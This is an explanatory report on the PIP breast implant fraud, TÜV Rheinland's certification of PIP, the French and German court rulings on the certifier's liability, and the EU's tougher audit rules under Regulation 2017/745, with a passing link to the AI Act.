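# The PIP breast implant scandal, the EU's stricter device rules and third-party assessment under the AI Act

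## How PIP's implants were certified and how the fraud worked

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, in 1991. Its factory was in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon. For most of its last decade, PIP filled many of its implants with a gel it made from industrial silicone, while declaring that it used a medical gel from the supplier NuSil. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certification company, audited PIP throughout those years and kept approving its procedures. French inspectors discovered the industrial gel in March 2010, and a court put the company into liquidation that same month.

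The case matters beyond medicine because EU law leaves much of the checking of risky products to private firms like TÜV, which the manufacturers hire. PIP's fraud helped bring about the EU's stricter device rules of 2017. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also relies on such firms to check some high-risk AI systems, which carry the same CE mark.

### The European model

Since the 1980s, much EU product law has followed the New Approach. The legislature writes only the "essential requirements" that a product must meet, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard, a product that complies with it is presumed to conform to the law. Manufacturers may prove compliance in some other way, but most use the standard, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under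 the EU's New Approach*. The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking to declare that the product meets EU requirements, and may sell it across the EU.

Conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements. For low-risk products, the manufacturer does this alone. For riskier ones, a notified body takes part. This is an organisation, usually a private firm, that a member state has designated for the work and notified to the Commission. The manufacturer picks a notified body from the European list and pays it under a private contract.

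PIP picked a German notified body, TÜV. A notified body answers to the authority of the country that designated it, so TÜV answered to Germany's authority rather than France's. After the scandal, the French health directorate (DGS) and AFSSAPS, the French device agency at the time, went through their archives. Their February 2012 report, *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, points out that a notified body had to tell its own authority which certificates it had issued or withdrawn, but that nobody had to pass on the audit reports routinely. French officials learned of most of TÜV's audits only afterwards.

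PIP took the certification route in Annex II of Directive 93/42/EEC (the Devices Directive), the law then in force. This route gave the notified body three tasks, which the Court of Justice of the European Union sets out in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. First, the notified body had to audit the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its documented procedures for design, purchasing, production and inspection. This audit had to include a factory visit. Second, it had to examine the design dossier, the file that describes a device's design, materials and performance. Third, after certification, it had to carry out surveillance, meaning periodic audits (about once a year in practice) to check whether the manufacturer still followed the approved system.

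The procedure did not include routine testing of finished products. The notified body was allowed, but not required, to request tests while it examined a dossier and to visit the factory unannounced and test there. TÜV Rheinland states in its own account, *PIP breast implants* (2023), that it certified PIP's quality system, as the law required, and never tested the implants. A manufacturer had to tell the notified body before changing a raw material. The procedure therefore depended a good deal on what the manufacturer chose to record and show.

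### The certificates

France suspended the use of silicone implants in January 1992, following the United States, and allowed them again in September 1994. From May 1995, it suspended the sale of implants filled with anything but saline. PIP sold saline implants in France and exported silicone ones. AFSSAPS allowed PIP's silicone implants onto the French market on 18 April 2001, after months of correspondence in which PIP supplied test data on NuSil's materials.

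TÜV approved PIP's quality system on 22 October 1997, extended the certificate to silicone implants in June 1999, and renewed its approval on 17 October 2002, 15 March 2004 and 13 December 2007.

In 2003 the Commission moved breast implants into Class III, the highest risk class, with effect from 1 September. The notified body examines the design dossier of every Class III product, but only a sample for the classes below. PIP submitted the design of its silicone implant on 25 February 2004. TÜV's auditors had already reviewed the technical file during a visit the previous November, and TÜV issued a design certificate nineteen days after the application. It issued a second on 27 May 2009. The stricter class had brought closer scrutiny of the dossier, but both times the dossier described NuSil gel while PIP was filling many of its implants with something else.

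DGS/Afssaps list thirteen TÜV visits between October 1996 and January 2010. The first was a preliminary audit. After each of the others, TÜV either supported a certificate or kept one in force. Six visits took place after October 2002, the date from which the criminal investigation found the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union recorded eight visits from 1998 to 2008, one fewer than the French list, and said TÜV had announced all eight in advance. The last audit ended on 27 January 2010, seven weeks before the French inspectors arrived.

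French officials also inspected the factory in 1996, after an anonymous tip, and found that PIP tested very few finished implants, often stored returned ones without analysing them, and had reported no incidents to the authorities. AFSSAPS inspected in June 2001 and found one batch in which PIP had mixed the two components of the NuSil gel at 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP blamed a weighing error and withdrew the batch, and AFSSAPS closed all its findings that December. It did not inspect the factory again for almost nine years. In that time it had between five and nine medical device inspectors for a market of nearly two million products. The US Food and Drug Administration had sent PIP a warning letter about its manufacturing practice in June 2000, but the French authorities did not see it at the time.

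### The gel and how PIP hid it

NuSil supplied a gel formulated for breast implants, in two parts that the implant manufacturer mixes to a fixed protocol. PIP made its own gel from industrial products, including a silicone oil called Baysilone. Two of the raw-material makers later confirmed to AFSSAPS that they had not intended these products for implants and had not run safety studies for that use. The 2010 inspection of PIP found no document on whether the body would tolerate the gel, and no record of which gel had gone into which implant. One employee told AFSSAPS that there was no written procedure for making it. Some models did contain NuSil gel, so a woman could not know which gel her implants contained unless a surgeon removed them. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, PIP's motive was to save money.

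Sources disagree on when the substitution began. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, gives the criminal investigation's finding of October 2002, the same month in which TÜV renewed its approval. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write "around 2000", and other accounts give 2001. Mas told the inspectors that he had used PIP gel all along. AFSSAPS had laboratory results that fit the later date. It had asked PIP for five silicone implants in June 2001, and its tests on PIP implants, which it summed up in April 2003, found only NuSil gel. But PIP supplied the implants, and if it was already using its own gel, it would hardly have sent ones that contained it.

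PIP deleted records of its unapproved gel purchases from the computerised purchasing database, and staff hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les dispositifs médicaux en question* reported that a former employee spoke of a double database meant to defeat the certifier's checks. The auditors received a complete set of papers, including batch records and production instructions, all describing NuSil gel.

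Accounts conflict on whether PIP falsified its gel purchase records. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP also falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. The Cour de cassation records no falsification of the NuSil purchases, which would mean that PIP's books still showed how little approved gel it was buying for the number of implants it made. The court's account is better supported because it draws on the criminal investigation.

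### What gave it away

The first complaints came from surgeons. Health professionals sent AFSSAPS 8 incident reports on PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. A surgeon in Marseille sent 12 of the 2008 and 2009 reports. He wrote to the agency in November 2008, got no answer, wrote again by registered post in October 2009, and received a reply on 3 March 2010.

PIP's own reports showed the same trend more strongly, with 84 ruptures in 2007, 120 in 2008 and 124 in 2009. Only two of the other seven manufacturers had reported any incidents, so for a consistent comparison AFSSAPS counted only reports from health professionals. It attributed PIP's rising figures to over-reporting. By the measure AFSSAPS used, PIP did not stand out from the other manufacturers until after the fraud was public. The table uses DGS/Afssaps figures to show the ruptures health professionals had reported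 as a share of all silicone implants each manufacturer had sold in France.

| Maker | End of 2007 | End of 2009 | End of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.42% |
| Sebbin | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| Allergan | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Eurosilicone | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Mentor | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Pérouse | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Much of the jump in 2010 comes from surgeons reporting old cases. If they had reported them promptly, PIP's rate for 2009 would have been about twice as high and well above everyone else's.

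On 26 November 2009, an expert who sat on the national incident commission forwarded a tip-off to AFSSAPS with photographs of drums of raw material that did not come from NuSil. One label carried PIP's name and town. Two weeks later, the agency's director-general passed on a Paris surgeon's remarks about early ruptures. AFSSAPS called PIP to a meeting and asked for its supplier records. After finding in February 2010 that some of the documents did not tally, it decided to inspect the company.

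The regulator gave PIP five days' notice. The tip had gone to its device evaluation department, while the inspectorate, a separate department, had heard about ruptures and did not suspect fraud. On 15 March, while preparing, the inspector saw a photograph of drums of an industrial silicone called Silop. The inspection began on 16 March and uncovered the fraud the next day. TÜV had also announced its visits and found nothing, so notice alone does not explain the difference. After seeing the photograph, this inspector had something to look for.

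The 2012 report concluded that even an unannounced inspection might not have exposed so elaborate a deception, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances*. The two bodies that reached this conclusion had missed the fraud themselves, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that staff hid the gel only when they knew someone was coming.

TÜV suspended the design certificate for the silicone implants on 26 March, and AFSSAPS banned their sale and use on 29 March. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March, and TÜV withdrew all the company's certificates on 6 April.

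### The harm

Nobody knows exactly how many women received PIP implants, because most countries kept no adequate register. *Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)* (2014), by the EU's scientific committee on new health risks (SCENIHR), estimated about 400,000 worldwide; other figures are nearer 300,000. The Guardian's *PIP breast implants do not increase cancer risk, study finds* (2013) gave about 47,000 for Britain. *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013), by AFSSAPS's successor ANSM, estimated 30,000 for France from sales volumes.

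Half of those French women, 14,990, had their implants removed by the end of 2012. The ruptures doctors detected had happened after 6.3 years on average, while breast implants usually last more than ten. Of the women who had implants removed, 10,900 had shown no sign of trouble and did so as a precaution. In 1,603 of them, the surgeon found that an implant had ruptured, leaked or otherwise failed.

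It is harder to say how much more often PIP implants broke than others. AFSSAPS surveyed eleven surgeons who had fitted 10,924 of them, and the surgeons' rupture rates ran from zero to 10%. In a hospital series from Rouen, 23 of 192 implants (12%) had ruptured. These rates are many times those in the table, mainly because surgeons rarely report ruptures. SCENIHR agreed that PIP implants ruptured more often and earlier than others but thought the difference was hard to quantify because records for other makes are poor. The abstract of its report, which National Health Executive reprinted, also points to inferior shells or faulty manufacture in a number of batches, so the gel may not explain all the ruptures.

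The findings on toxicity were milder than many women had feared. SCENIHR noted that PIP implants contained higher concentrations of certain small silicone molecules, the siloxanes D4, D5 and D6. But it found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant is more dangerous to health than a ruptured implant of another make, according to the British regulator's summary in Building Better Healthcare's *PIP breast implants no threat to health, new report finds*. An expert group of England's National Health Service had reached a similar view in 2012 from data on 240,000 implants of various makes and 5,600 removal operations. According to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2012), the group concluded that PIP implants were substandard because they ruptured more often, but found no evidence of a significant added risk of clinical problems while they remained intact. Inflammation occurred with and without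 rupture and was the main adverse effect in the French reports.

Cancer caused the greatest alarm. In November 2011 AFSSAPS learned that a woman with PIP implants had died of anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. By the end of 2012 it had also received 64 reports of breast adenocarcinoma, the common form of breast cancer. Some cases would occur among tens of thousands of women anyway. France's national cancer institute found no higher rate of either cancer in women with PIP implants than in women with other makes, and no higher rate of adenocarcinoma than in women in general. SCENIHR also found no evidence of a higher cancer risk. The lymphoma may be linked to breast implants in general, a possibility the US Food and Drug Administration had raised in January 2011, before the French case.

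### The convictions

In December 2013 a French court sentenced several PIP managers to prison, and Mas to four years. On 2 May 2016 an appeal court found the managers guilty of aggravated deception and fraud. TÜV had taken action against PIP in February 2011 for deceiving it about the gel, and TÜV Rheinland stresses that Mas's sentence was "notably for fraud against TÜV Rheinland". The criminal courts thus treated the certifier as one of the victims. Mas died in 2019. With PIP bankrupt, thousands of the women who had received its implants brought civil claims against TÜV instead.

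## What the courts required of the certifier

The women who sued TÜV had to show that it had failed to do something the law required, and that it owed this duty to them as well as to its client, PIP. The EU's highest court ruled on what a certifier must do in every member state, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim compensation. German and French courts then applied the same EU rule to audits of the same factory and reached opposite results.

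### The duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt, the claimant in the leading case, received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sought €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that a check of PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. In April 2015 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice), asked the EU court what the Devices Directive required of a notified body.

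The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that the directive imposed no general duty on certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. TÜV therefore did not breach its duties merely by announcing all eight of its visits.

Several parties had argued that these measures were entirely optional and that notified bodies should have broad discretion over them. The Court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion. But the directive also required them to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a manufacturer no longer complied, and they could not fulfil that duty if they were free to ignore signs of trouble. The Court therefore held that a notified body is "under a duty to be alert". When evidence indicates that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, including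 deciding whether the certificate can remain in force.

The Court did not define what counts as evidence or how hard a certifier must look for it. Under this rule, a certifier needs a reason to examine a manufacturer's records, so it can miss evidence that appears only in those records. Much of the later dispute was about this gap.

### Germany finds no warning signs

Schmitt's case returned to Germany, where the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed it on 22 June 2017 (*Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie*, 2017). The court accepted the Zweibrücken appeal court's finding that TÜV had no reason before December 2008 to make unannounced inspections, test implants or read PIP's records.

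The court considered each possible warning sign. A warning from the US regulator concerned saline implants, and TÜV had not learned of it until 2011. A British report from December 2000 dealt with soybean oil as an alternative filling, not PIP's reliability. Schmitt's lawyers also argued that silicone implants were inherently suspect, since they belong to the highest risk class and a manufacturer can easily swap the gel without anyone noticing. The court called this an abstract danger, which was not enough to require special checks.

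Schmitt's lawyers presented some evidence too late for the Bundesgerichtshof, which could not consider new facts. In June 2017 they cited testimony from the French criminal proceedings that the US regulator had published its warning online in 2001, and passages from a French regulators' report to show that PIP had needed special monitoring since 2002. Schmitt had filed the report earlier but had not explained which parts supported her case. The judgment therefore rests on what she had proved, and TÜV may have been able to know more.

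German courts also ruled against other claimants. By November 2023, TÜV Rheinland counted more than 240 decisions in its favour, from 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts.

### The French cases

French courts heard two main groups of claims. One grew out of a lawsuit by PIP's insurer, Allianz, in which distributors of the implants brought in TÜV as a defendant. A clinic that had used the implants began the other in April 2014, and thousands of women joined.

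| Court | Distributors' case | Clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Toulon commercial court | 2013: TÜV liable | January 2017: TÜV liable |
| Aix-en-Provence appeal court | July 2015: no fault | February 2021: TÜV liable |
| Cour de cassation | October 2018: Aix ruling quashed | |
| Paris appeal court | May 2021: TÜV liable | |
| Cour de cassation | May 2023: fault upheld, other parts quashed | May 2023: fault upheld, other parts quashed |

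The 2013 judgment awarded about 1,700 women provisional payments of €3,400 each, and TÜV paid out €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Two years later the Aix court cleared the company, finding that it had "respected the obligations incumbent upon it" (Reuters, *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case*, 2015). The Cour de cassation then overturned that ruling and ordered a new hearing (Hielard and Taix, 2018).

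In that 2018 ruling, the French court made the duty to be alert more concrete. If there are signs that a device may not comply, a notified body must check the devices, check the records of raw-material purchases, or make an unannounced visit.

### The materials check

A materials check compares how much raw material a manufacturer has bought with how many products it has made from it. French criminal investigators made this comparison for PIP. They found that its purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and that in 2004 it bought none but made about 20,000 silicone implants.

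Assuming an average of 300 grams of gel per implant, a figure that doesn't come from the case, those 20,000 implants needed six tonnes. At 200 to 400 grams each, they needed four to eight tonnes. When TÜV's auditors were in the factory from 24 to 26 November 2004, PIP had not ordered any of the approved gel for almost eleven months.

TÜV argued before the Cour de cassation that auditors do not normally check whether a manufacturer buys enough materials. Under the professional standards, auditors work by sampling. They review some documents, question some employees and follow a few randomly chosen batches to see whether the manufacturer orders, receives and stores its materials according to the approved procedure.

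TÜV also said that the comparison would have been difficult. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel from those for PIP's many other raw materials, including seven other NuSil silicone gels, then count the implants of the right model and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV said that this made sense only if someone already suspected the gel, and that nobody did. It added that notified bodies did not receive the incident reports, and that PIP's reported rupture rate had looked ordinary until late 2009.

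The Cour de cassation rejected these arguments in May 2023. Auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit. PIP had not falsified the NuSil entries in its books. The mismatch was therefore an obvious anomaly in records the auditors were already checking, and it justified an unannounced visit. TÜV could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered. The purchase records were enough to establish fault, so the court did not need to settle the argument about rupture rates.

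The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had gone further. Its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) makes the duty to be alert stricter for products suspected of being risky, so TÜV had to examine PIP's materials accounts. This comes close to the general duty to read business records that the EU court had ruled out, and it conflicts with the German view that abstract danger is not enough. The Cour de cassation's reasoning is easier to reconcile with EU law because it starts from the information the auditors already had.

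TÜV's point about complexity has some merit for a year in which PIP merely bought too little gel, since stocks might explain a shortfall. It is much weaker for 2004, because stocks could explain that year only if PIP had several tonnes of gel in storage after two years of falling purchases. The sampling argument also shows a weakness in the method, since an auditor who checks a few purchase orders and finds nothing wrong with them will not notice that others are missing.

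The French reasoning depends on the NuSil records being genuine. If PIP falsified invoices, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write, its own books would have balanced, and only NuSil's delivery figures could have revealed the discrepancy.

### Whether an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud

The claimants also had to show that TÜV's failure made a difference. The Aix court held that an unannounced visit would necessarily have led the auditors to the unapproved gel, because employees hid it only when they knew an audit was coming. The Cour de cassation accepted this. The Paris court reasoned similarly that, because of PIP's large output, staff would have had no time to hide the drums and the orders for industrial gel. According to the German courts, PIP also switched production to the certified process before each announced visit.

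TÜV objected that an unannounced visit serves to follow up a particular suspicion and is not a search of the premises, and that the French judges had simply asserted that it would have uncovered the fraud. The objection has some merit, since an auditor who arrived unannounced to look at sterilisation records might never have examined the gel. But an auditor prompted by the purchase records would have started by asking what PIP was putting into its implants, and staff would have had no chance to switch production beforehand. It may be too strong to say that such a visit would "necessarily" have uncovered the fraud, but it seems likely.

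### The French subsidiary

TÜV's German company was the notified body, but auditors from a sister company, TÜV Rheinland France, carried out the audits or took part in them. The Toulon court held in 2017 that this arrangement circumvented the directive. The Aix court disagreed, and the Cour de cassation agreed with the Aix court, because a notified body may subcontract establishing and verifying facts. TÜV Rheinland France was still liable for its own failure to notice the same signs in the purchasing department.

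The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the ruling in the distributors' case, contains the more damaging finding that the subsidiary's auditors, who signed the final audit reports, played down the importance of the deviations they found and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The subsidiary also became increasingly close to PIP.

The deviations concerned sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling, and the ruling describes them as significant and recurring. TÜV replied that such problems gave no hint about the gel. One of them concerned the demineralised water for the machine that washed the implants. TÜV also said that PIP had taken corrective action on every point. The Paris judges were more concerned that problems had accumulated at a company TÜV knew to be a major world supplier.

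The auditors had found real problems themselves but judged that these did not matter much, so PIP's deception cannot explain this part of the failure.

### From what date TÜV was liable

Which women can claim depends on when TÜV's liability starts. The Aix court held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 to March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the Paris court chose a shorter period, from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010.

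The Cour de cassation found that both appeal courts had contradicted themselves. The Aix court held that the auditors' failure to notice the mismatch in November 2004 had allowed PIP to mark its implants in 2001, though it accepted that the fraud began in late 2002. The Paris court rejected part of a distributor's claim because it thought TÜV had no reason for an unannounced visit until September 2006. But it had also found that PIP's accounts, which the auditors could see, showed too few purchases of approved gel before that date and none in 2004.

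Together, the two rulings suggest that liability starts from the audit of November 2004, though purchases had already fallen by the audit a year earlier. If so, women who received implants between April 2001 and late 2004 would lose the claim that the Aix court had given them, while those who received theirs between then and September 2006 would gain one that the Paris court had denied.

The Cour de cassation sent the cases to the Lyon appeal court to decide these matters again. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that Lyon's judgments could themselves be appealed. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites rulings of 31 January and 5 June 2024 in which the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable, because it should have carried out inspections that might have detected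 the defect.

### To whom a certifier answers

The Zweibrücken court had rejected Schmitt's claim partly because it thought TÜV's certification only helped the manufacturer meet the conditions for selling its product. The EU court disagreed and held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who receive the device.

This did not mean that those people could claim damages under the directive. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance but did not specify who could sue them. National law therefore decides who can sue, but a country may not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

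The Bundesgerichtshof did not need to settle the matter in Schmitt's case because it found no breach. It settled the matter on 27 February 2020 in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020). In that case, a health insurer wanted TÜV to reimburse it €50,287.15 for further operations on 26 women. The appeal court in Nuremberg had dismissed the claim without examining how TÜV had done its work, because it held that TÜV owed the women nothing in any case.

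The Bundesgerichtshof agreed that the women had no claim under the contract between PIP and TÜV. PIP had hired TÜV to get its products onto the market, and patients did not know TÜV was involved. They also could not treat the CE marking as a special seal of quality, since every such device had to carry it.

But German law also allows a claim against someone who culpably breaks a rule meant to protect the claimant, and the court held that the rules on certifying Class III devices are of this kind. In Europe, certification takes the place of approval by a public authority. People can sue an authority that approves a medicine negligently, so it would be odd to exempt a private body that does the equivalent job for devices. The court was also concerned that if the manufacturer alone could sue, a certifier would risk damages only for being too strict.

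For the appeal, the judges had assumed that TÜV breached its duties, which TÜV denied. They sent the case back to the court in Nuremberg to establish whether it had.

The 2020 ruling qualifies TÜV's statement of November 2023 that German courts had concluded "unanimously" and "across all instances" that it fulfilled its duties. The Nuremberg court had made no finding on whether TÜV did so, and the Bundesgerichtshof overturned that court's dismissal of the insurer's claim. TÜV's statement cites the 2017 judgment but not the 2020 one. It also says that the last German claim had failed, which implies that the insurer's case had ended by then. The legal rule still stands, and it allows patients in Germany to sue a negligent certifier.

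French courts allowed more women to claim, and for more kinds of harm. They compensated anxiety, because health authorities had advised women to have regular checks and, in some countries, to have the implants removed even without symptoms. In 2021 the Aix court admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000, which would total about €40 million if every woman received one. It rejected claims from another 6,205 women whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. The Cour d'appel de Paris awarded advances of €3,000 to €6,000 on the final compensation, depending on what each woman had asked for and when she had joined the case.

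The Cour de cassation also allowed claims from women and distributors outside the EU. It reasoned that the CE marking inspires confidence abroad too, because it shows that a product has gone through strict checks. The German judges had given the marking much less weight, but they were deciding a narrower point about contracts.

### Why France and Germany diverged

By 2020 the two countries' highest civil courts largely agreed on the law. Both accepted the duty to be alert and that patients could sue a certifier that had breached it. They differed mainly over what TÜV's auditors had seen.

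The EU court, relying on the account it received from Germany, wrote that TÜV never inspected PIP's business records. The Bundesgerichtshof treated it as undisputed that TÜV had not inspected them regularly. French courts, however, found that auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. Whether the auditors looked at the purchases matters because they had a duty to investigate only if they had evidence of a problem, and the missing orders were that evidence.

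Timing and procedure help explain why the courts found such different facts. Schmitt lost at first instance in March 2013, before the French criminal court had convicted anyone, and the Bundesgerichtshof had to rely on the facts the lower courts had found. The Aix and Paris judgments of 2021 came after the criminal investigation had produced PIP's purchase figures and statements from the auditors.

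TÜV points out that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims, which makes France the exception. But a dismissal carries less weight if the court had not seen the purchase figures, and the Bundesgerichtshof had not seen them when it ruled in 2017.

Together, the rulings had an awkward result under the old directive, because a certifier that never examined a manufacturer's books was safer in court than one that examined them and overlooked the evidence in them.

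## Unannounced audits and the supervision of certifiers under Regulation 2017/745

The EU removed that advantage seven weeks after the Schmitt ruling. On 5 April 2017 it adopted Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the Device Regulation), which requires notified bodies to visit factories unannounced and test products. For the riskiest devices, they must also test key materials and, where appropriate, carry out a materials check. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of the law, and the notified bodies' trade association says this would largely end unannounced visits.

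### How far PIP caused the reform

The EU was working on its device rules before the fraud was discovered. It had amended the old directives in 2007, and the impact assessment behind the Commission's 2012 proposal for a new law used evidence collected from 2006 onwards, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025).

By late 2011 the press and politicians were heavily criticising the rules, mainly because of PIP, and the European Parliament passed a resolution in June 2012. Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes had also turned out to be unsafe, but the main weakness there seems to have been too little clinical data rather than deception. PIP therefore best explains the new rules on audits and certifiers, while the hips and meshes better explain the stricter demands for clinical evidence, which manufacturers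 name as one of the main costs of the reform.

Parliament wanted to go further than the Commission. In July 2013 its internal market committee voted 32 to none, with four abstentions, for 148 amendments, including closer scrutiny of notified bodies (Citeline's *European Parliament Committee Proposes Enhanced Device Reg Reforms*). That September the health committee backed an extra review of high-risk devices before sale. The head of Eucomed, the manufacturers' trade group, called this review a "PMA in disguise", after the American system in which a public authority approves such devices (Citeline's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry*).

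The final law contains a milder version. For Class III implants, the notified body sends its report on the clinical evidence to an expert panel, which may give an opinion. This review would not have stopped PIP, because its dossier described the approved NuSil gel. Manufacturers also still choose and pay their notified body, which is usually a private firm.

### The stopgap rules of 2013

The new law took more than four years to pass. In the meantime, the European Commission issued two measures under the old directives, both published on 25 September 2013. Implementing Regulation 920/2013 was binding and set clearer requirements for how member states designate and monitor notified bodies. *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) set out how notified bodies should audit but created no new obligations.

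The recommendation acknowledged that there was no established practice for unannounced audits. It advised notified bodies to carry out one at least every third year, at unpredictable times, with at least two auditors and for at least a day. They should visit more often if a device was high-risk or if they had reason to suspect the manufacturer. During the visit they should take a recently made product, preferably straight from the production line, trace its critical materials and, if necessary, test it. They should also examine at least two critical processes, such as purchasing or sterilisation.

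Much of the advice was practical. A manufacturer in a country that requires visas should give its notified body an invitation with the date left blank. It should also tell the notified body when it would not be making the certified devices, so that auditors did not arrive at an idle factory. The contract should let the notified body end the relationship if it lost unannounced access, and require the manufacturer to pay for the visits.

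The recommendation also called for auditors to check raw materials, as French investigators had done using PIP's books, wherever a substitution could be dangerous.

The advice was not binding, but the Commission asked member states to consider a certifier's readiness to make unannounced audits when deciding whether to designate it or renew its designation, so a certifier that ignored the advice risked its business. In *Schmitt*, the court then found no general duty to make such audits, and the trade press questioned whether certifiers still needed to make them (Informa's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*).

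### What auditors must do now

The Device Regulation settled that question. Annex IX of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) contains the audit rules for the certification route closest to the one PIP used. The table compares that annex with the earlier texts.

| | Devices Directive | 2013 recommendation | Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular surveillance | Periodic | Yearly | At least every 12 months |
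| Unannounced audits | May make them | Should, at least every third year | Shall, at least every five years |
| Testing products during them | May test | Should check a sample, and test if necessary | Shall test a sample from the factory or the market |
| Materials check | No general duty to read business records | Should, where a swapped material could cause risks | Shall for Class III, "where appropriate" |

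The change from "may" to "shall" matters most for liability, because a certifier that has made no unannounced visit in five years has now broken the law, even if it had no evidence of a problem. However, a certifier that does only the minimum the Regulation requires will visit less often than the Commission recommended in 2013.

Both regular and unannounced audits must include the manufacturer's premises and, where appropriate, those of its suppliers and subcontractors. The notified body must plan its unannounced visits and keep the plan from the manufacturer. Before each visit, it must decide how to choose samples and what tests to run. If a sample differs from the approved design, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

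Manufacturers must now also give their notified body the findings of their own safety monitoring between visits, including what they have learned from incidents. TÜV said certifiers did not receive this information in PIP's day. The requirement helps more with careless manufacturers than with dishonest ones, because the manufacturer supplies the information.

### Whether these rules would have caught PIP

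The materials check fits the PIP case best. Breast implants entered Class III in September 2003, so the present rules would have required TÜV to test the essential materials as part of its surveillance from then on. A materials check at the November 2004 audit would have exposed the missing gel purchases.

The words "where appropriate" leave certifiers some room to skip the comparison, but a certifier would find it hard to defend skipping it for an implant whose filling nobody can identify from the outside. For Class III devices, the EU legislature has now largely accepted the argument, which failed in Schmitt's case, that the ease of swapping a material is itself a reason for special checks.

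A fraudster who knows about the check can defeat it with falsified invoices of the kind that Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe. PIP could also have defeated it by leaving some of its output out of the books, or by buying the approved gel and not using it. But buying the gel would have cost PIP the savings that motivated the fraud, unless PIP could resell it. Annex IX allows visits to suppliers, which could expose fake invoices, but requires them only where appropriate.

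Unannounced audits don't depend on the books in the same way. The criminal investigation dated the fraud from October 2002, and the fraud ended in March 2010. With at most five years between unannounced visits, TÜV would have made at least one in that time, but perhaps not until October 2007. With the three-year interval of 2013, it would have made at least two, the first by October 2005. If output stayed near its 2004 level, tens of thousands of implants could have left the factory between October 2005 and October 2007.

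During that visit TÜV would have had to test a sample of implants. Because PIP used two gels, the result would have depended partly on which implants the auditors picked. If half of the implants contained the industrial gel, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only a fifth contained it, the chance would have been 67%. These proportions are illustrative, but even a small sample would probably have included the industrial gel.

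The auditors would then have had to test the chemistry of the filling, because a test of whether the shell tears would not have shown what was inside. Laboratories could do this, since AFSSAPS's tests had been able to identify NuSil gel. Under the 2013 recommendation, auditors were to follow the manufacturer's own test procedure once they had validated it, and they could let the manufacturer run the test while they watched. The Device Regulation requires the notified body to specify the procedure, which is safer if the body considers that the manufacturer might substitute materials.

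Those tests also show why the source of a sample matters, since PIP itself had supplied the implants. Under the Device Regulation, notified bodies can take products from the production line or buy them on the market, where a manufacturer cannot easily swap in good ones. A company that used two gels could still send the better implants to countries where it expected checks, but it would have to do so for years.

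The new rules would probably have worked against PIP if auditors had used them to check the gel. They do less to stop auditors from noticing significant, recurring problems and playing them down, as the French courts found had happened at PIP. Certifiers must act against the certificate when samples differ from the approved design. For faults in sterilisation or complaint handling, they still have to judge how serious the faults are, and the manufacturer is still their client.

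### Supervising the certifiers

To control that conflict of interest, the Device Regulation limits how long auditors can work with one client. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Other members of the team must also rotate, at intervals the notified body chooses. The French subsidiary that audited PIP had become increasingly close to the company. Rotation would have brought in people with no history there, although they would still have worked for a firm that wanted to keep the contract.

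The regulation also bars certifiers from tying assessors' pay to the results of their assessments. A certifier may subcontract parts of an audit but not the whole, and each audit team must include someone who has assessed the technology before. A manufacturer must disclose earlier applications to other notified bodies for the same quality system, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient body.

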